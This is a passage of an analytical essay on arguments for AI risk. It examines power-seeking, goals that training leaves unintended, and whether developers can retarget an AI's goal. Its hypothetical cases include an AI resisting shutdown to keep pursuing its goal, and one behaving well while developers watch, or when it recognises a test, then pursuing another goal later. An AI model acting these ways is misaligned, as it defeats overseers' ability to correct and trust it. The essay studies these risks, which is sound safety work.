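If we have only seen the robot deal with boxes, doors and floors, though, we need a reason to expect it to treat a person the same way. A world model and an evaluator would give us one, because the robot would predict that it will never reach the charger if someone switches it off, and would rank that outcome low. In a footnote, Carlsmith restates the argument without mentioning agency. If a system promotes a certain kind of outcome in many complex circumstances, we should expect it to do the same in a new one,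 where seeking power would promote that outcome. He notes that the argument depends mostly on this expectation, which is less likely to hold if training discouraged any power-seeking that the developers could see.

The argument therefore holds under the intentional-stance criterion if the attributed goals predict what the system does in new situations, including when someone tries to stop it. Goals that merely fit its past behaviour aren't enough.

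Meeting the causal criterion isn't enough either, unless the predictions and rankings control most of what the system does. In thousands of puzzles, Leela's chess network found the winning move and then played a safer one. Similarly, a system might work out that power would be useful but have habits from training that stop it from acting on this. Carlsmith considers an AI that manages an electrical grid and, against its designers' wishes, plans to supply only one of two towns. It might never consider plans to take control of anything else. He accepts that such systems are possible but calls their design "a delicate dance", because the system's own model of the world would show how much taking control could achieve.

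A system's ability to plan around people does not depend on whether it is modular enough for an engineer to replace its goal.

A common objection is that most people do not seem very interested in power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how hard power is to get. Few people devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Simple AI systems have also learned to take control of useful objects. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, teams were rewarded only for staying hidden or for finding the hiders, yet both learned to move and lock blocks and ramps. Carlsmith says it isn't clear how much planning to attribute to these systems, so the behaviour could be observed without first settling whether they contained a world model and an evaluator.

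Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made a more serious objection to Soares. A language model asked to achieve X may suggest good ways around every obstacle to X, and it will do the same for Y if the prompt asks for Y instead. This counts as wanting by Soares's standard, but people can control what the model wants by changing the prompt. Christiano thinks that arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what the system wants, and he accuses Soares of switching between two meanings of "want". One defender of Soares replied that a system still has wants even if people can control them, and that controllability is a separate question.

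Both points seem right, and together they show that the argument also needs the premise that the system will keep pursuing its goal when the people in charge want it to stop or do something else. This premise is still about behaviour, so an experimenter could test it by changing the request halfway through a task and seeing whether the system adopts the new target or finds a way back to the old one.

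Another of Soares's critics described a system in which no part of the AI needs to want the long-term outcome. Suppose an AI works on a six-month project, and a person rates its actions each hour by how much they seem to help the project. The AI may learn to take actions that the rater will like, while the rater is the one who cares how the project ends. Companies often work like this, with a manager who cares about the long term and employees who do the next task. Together, the AI and the rater work around obstacles for six months, but it wouldn't follow that the AI would resist if the rater cancelled the project.

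Researchers can measure some of this from behaviour. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success on long tasks. Scores on a simple adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark for fixing software. This preliminary result fits Soares's claim that success on difficult tasks and the ability to adjust to surprises go together. The adaptability test doesn't measure whether a system keeps its goal when people try to change that goal, which is the disputed premise.

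### Goals that training does not reveal

Training adjusts a system according to what it does, so training can't distinguish two systems that do the same things. Suppose the charger was in cell 5 throughout the corridor robot's training, so the robot received only five of its ten possible observations. One network may have learned to go to the charger and another to go to cell 5. Both would act the same way in those five situations and have a perfect record. They would act differently in the other five, where the charger is in cell 1, because the first would head for cell 1 and the second for cell 5.

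The general argument is:

1. Developers select a system by its behaviour on training inputs.
2. Several different goals would lead to the same behaviour on those inputs.
3. Some of these goals lead to different behaviour on other inputs.
4. Therefore, a system can do perfectly in training and still pursue an unintended goal later.

Carlsmith notes that this can happen even if developers reward exactly the behaviour they want. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but people ended up wanting things like good meals and friends, and many use birth control.

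In a more worrying version, a system behaves well in training and waits to pursue another goal, because it predicts that its developers would change it if they saw it misbehave. Such a system must have a world model that includes itself and its developers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims, lists as a precondition that some AI systems will have this kind of awareness, knowing that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

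We can state the simpler version using only claims about behaviour in new situations, which is how Carlsmith defines alignment. A system is "fully aligned" if no physically possible input would lead it to misbehave because of its objectives, and "practically aligned" if none of the inputs it will actually receive would do so. He excludes direct changes to a network's weights, because a soldier can be loyal even if brain surgery could make him disloyal. A good score under the intentional stance for past behaviour doesn't establish either kind of alignment.

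Under Carlsmith's definition, a failure counts as misalignment only if the fault lies in the AI's objectives. An AI that tries to make money on the stock market and picks the wrong stock has made a mistake, but it isn't misaligned. A robot that goes to cell 5 when the charger is in cell 1 may want to be in cell 5, or it may have misread the lamp. More observations can often help decide between these explanations, though Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't rule out every alternative.

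A robot could also fail in this way without any evaluator. Training leaves five answers open, and there are 3⁵, or 243, ways to fill them in. Only two of these take the robot to cell 5 from every starting point and keep it there, by having it either stay in cell 5 or walk into the wall. Random answers would do this less than 1 per cent of the time, so we need some reason to expect the untested answers to be this consistent. An evaluator that ranks cell 5 highest would be one reason. A simpler one is that the lamp never changed in training, so the network may have learned to ignore it. The robot would then go to cell 5 whatever the lamp showed, even if the network contained no predictions or scores.

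The version with deliberate good behaviour does depend on a causal claim, because it explains why the system behaves well. A table might have one set of rows for when developers are watching and another, with very different actions, for when they are not. It could do as much damage as a system that waits for an opportunity to misbehave. But nothing about training would particularly favour filling in the second set that way, unless somebody planted those rows. A system that predicts consequences and has its own goal does have a reason to behave well when developers are watching and to stop when they are not.

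Causal evidence is most useful when new situations are hard to create. If a system can recognise a test, the test is in effect another training input, and good behaviour in it proves little. Developers might not see bad behaviour until the system is already in use. With access to its internals, they could try to find the system's prediction that they would correct bad behaviour, overwrite it with a prediction that nothing would happen, and see whether the system still behaved well. A similar test in the corridor would overwrite the robot's internal estimate of where the charger is. A robot that wants the charger should turn around, while one that wants cell 5 should carry on.

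Such tests can mislead, because the experimenter may have edited a variable that the robot doesn't use, or found a parasite feature. These problems affect the evidence, but the conclusion that a system may pursue an unintended goal after training still follows from the premises if we define "goal" by how the system behaves in new situations.

This argument doesn't require separable parts, though they would make the danger easier to understand. If a network had an accurate predictor and a separate evaluator with the wrong target, it could remain skilled in new situations while pursuing the wrong goal. Carlsmith has this kind of failure in mind when he compares misaligned behaviour to a heat-seeking missile that pursues the wrong target, rather than to a power plant that melts down.

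### Replacing the goal

If developers could find a system's goal and replace it, they wouldn't have to rely on training to produce the right one. Wentworth, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls his version of this proposal "Just Retarget the Search". We can put the case for it as follows:

1. A capable AI has internal concepts from which developers could specify a suitable goal, such as doing what the user intends.
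2. It has an internal search process that will pursue whatever goal it receives.
3. Developers have tools that can find both.
4. Therefore, they can align the AI by setting the search's goal to the one they have specified.

Wentworth expects the details to be messier. Developers would probably have to write the goal in terms of the AI's concepts, since they may not find a single concept that matches it. They might also have to reset the goal repeatedly during training, so that the AI didn't become dangerous while its search was still forming. The method would remove the gap between the goal developers choose and the goal the system learns. Developers would still have to decide which goal to choose, and Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, for which a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

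The intentional stance doesn't help an engineer with this task, because she may be able to predict everything the robot does by assuming its goal is to reach the charger and still not know what to edit.

If a system meets the causal criterion, someone could read its goal by finding the variable that determines how it ranks outcomes. Replacing the goal is harder, because a system can meet the causal criterion and still need a new predictor for each new goal. Gilg and colleagues steered a language model, but this did not give it a new goal that it pursued with all its usual skill.

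The proposal therefore needs modularity, meaning that developers can change the goal while the search and the world model continue to work. Rohin Shah doubts that capable systems will be modular in this way. He thinks that a search with a changeable goal is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with little evidence behind it. He also thinks that search takes a lot of computation. A model that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so it may consider ten, or perhaps a million. Its skill would then depend mostly on which plans it thinks of, and changing how it ranks them might not help.

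He and Wentworth discussed A* search, a standard method for finding short routes. It keeps a list of places that it could explore next and always picks the place n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of getting to n and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost. The estimate is called a heuristic. Suppose the corridor robot is in cell 4 and its heuristic is the distance to cell 5. An engineer changes its goal to cell 3 but leaves the heuristic alone. For cell 3, f is 1 + 2 = 3, and for cell 5, it is 1 + 0 = 1. The search therefore looks at cell 5 first. In the corridor this wastes one step, but in a large maze the search might explore most of the wrong half before it found the goal.

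Wentworth answered that good heuristics often depend on the environment and not on the goal. For example, we can estimate the distance between any two points in a maze by ignoring the walls and measuring in a straight line. If a system can produce such heuristics for itself, an engineer needs to change only the goal. He also pointed to people, such as a colleague who, over a couple of years, had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad by Christmas and organised weekly online events. Somebody who can take on such different tasks seems to have a search process that works for many goals.

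Another commenter found this less convincing for systems under pressure to be efficient. The chess program Stockfish combines a search with specialised knowledge about which positions lead to a win. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, that knowledge would be of little use, and its stored tables of endgames would be worthless. Others replied that an AI with general abilities can't rely so heavily on knowledge that serves only one goal. Shah eventually accepted that a system could have the structure Wentworth described, but still expected real systems to be much more specialised. He thought other safety methods had the advantage of working with weaker tools. In a debate between two AIs, for example, one could point out signs that the other was thinking about making pathogens, even if nobody could find or replace the other's goal.

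### The arguments side by side

The table gives the result of putting each criterion into each argument.

| Argument | Intentional stance | Causal | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very capable AI must plan and evaluate | Follows, but also covers imitation | Likely, but unproven | Does not follow |
| Planning systems will seek power | Follows by default if the goal predicts responses to new obstacles, including people | Follows by default if the planner controls most actions | Same as causal; separate parts add nothing |
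| Training can leave an unintended goal | Follows for goals that predict behaviour in new situations | Follows, and can explain deliberate good behaviour | Follows, but stronger than necessary |
| Developers can replace the goal | Does not follow | Follows for reading a goal, not for replacing it | Follows if developers can find the parts and choose a good goal |

The four arguments are often presented together, as if they concerned one kind of system. A person can consistently accept the second and third and reject the fourth. Evidence about behaviour may support the fear of power-seeking, but it would be a mistake to assume that the same evidence shows there is a goal for developers to replace.

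### Does danger depend only on capability?

Some people would say that none of these distinctions matters. If an enormous table could take over the world as well as any planner, it would be just as dangerous, regardless of how it chose its actions. Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Ngo contains much of the case for this view. He argued that everything an AI outputs affects the world, so an AI isn't safe just because its developers call it a problem solver. He also thinks that different skills are closely related. Anything that has learned to drive red cars can very nearly drive blue ones, and a system that can do outstanding research may similarly be close to one that can take over the world.

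Ngo thought that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals about the world. Yudkowsky agreed that a fairly shallow system might manage this. But he thought the first advanced systems would be needed to prevent other people from building a dangerous AI, and he doubted that such a system could do anything powerful enough for that.

Capability can't be the whole explanation, because equally capable systems can act differently. System A and a copy with the sign of its score reversed have the same predictor and the same motors, so they are equally capable, but one goes to the charger and the other avoids it. To know whether to worry about a capable system, we need some idea of which of its possible actions it will take. Carlsmith similarly argues that if we avoided words like "agency" and spoke only of AI systems that cause catastrophes, we would still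 have to explain why we expected any system to cause one.

The objection is correct about some decisions. If criminals might steal a system and give it their own goals, its owner needs to know what it could do for them, and its present goal is irrelevant. The same is true when a company has to decide how securely to contain a system before anyone understands it.

### Do the arguments need separable goals?

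The opposite objection is that the arguments are unconvincing unless a system has a goal that we could in principle take out and replace. If a network is a large collection of habits, each suited to situations like those in training, it may have nothing that would keep the same target in a completely new situation. It would then be misleading to talk about what the system "really wants". People who train current models report that the models are psychologically much more complicated than a machine with a single narrow goal. Wentworth himself mentions that if dangerous intelligence requires a search that can be given new goals, a system without such a search might not be very dangerous.

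But he presents this only as a possibility, and there are reasons to doubt it. The Sokoban network has no evaluator that an engineer could easily separate from its plans, yet it finds ways around obstacles on levels it has never seen. People may be another example. Shah did not expect anyone to be able to retarget an adult's search easily, even with complete access to the brain. Wentworth thought it could be done, but that the result would be very different from a normal human. If Shah is right, people pursue goals for decades, and sometimes seek power, without a goal that anyone could easily swap for another.

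The objection does weaken the reason to expect old behaviour in new situations. A separate evaluator would apply the same ranking everywhere, while a collection of habits might stop working when a system met an obstacle unlike any in its training. Tests with unfamiliar obstacles can help to show whether this happens. If a system without separable goals keeps failing such tests, there is less reason to fear that it will seek power. If it keeps passing them, it may be dangerous in the way that Carlsmith and Soares describe, and developers could not make it safe by replacing its goal.
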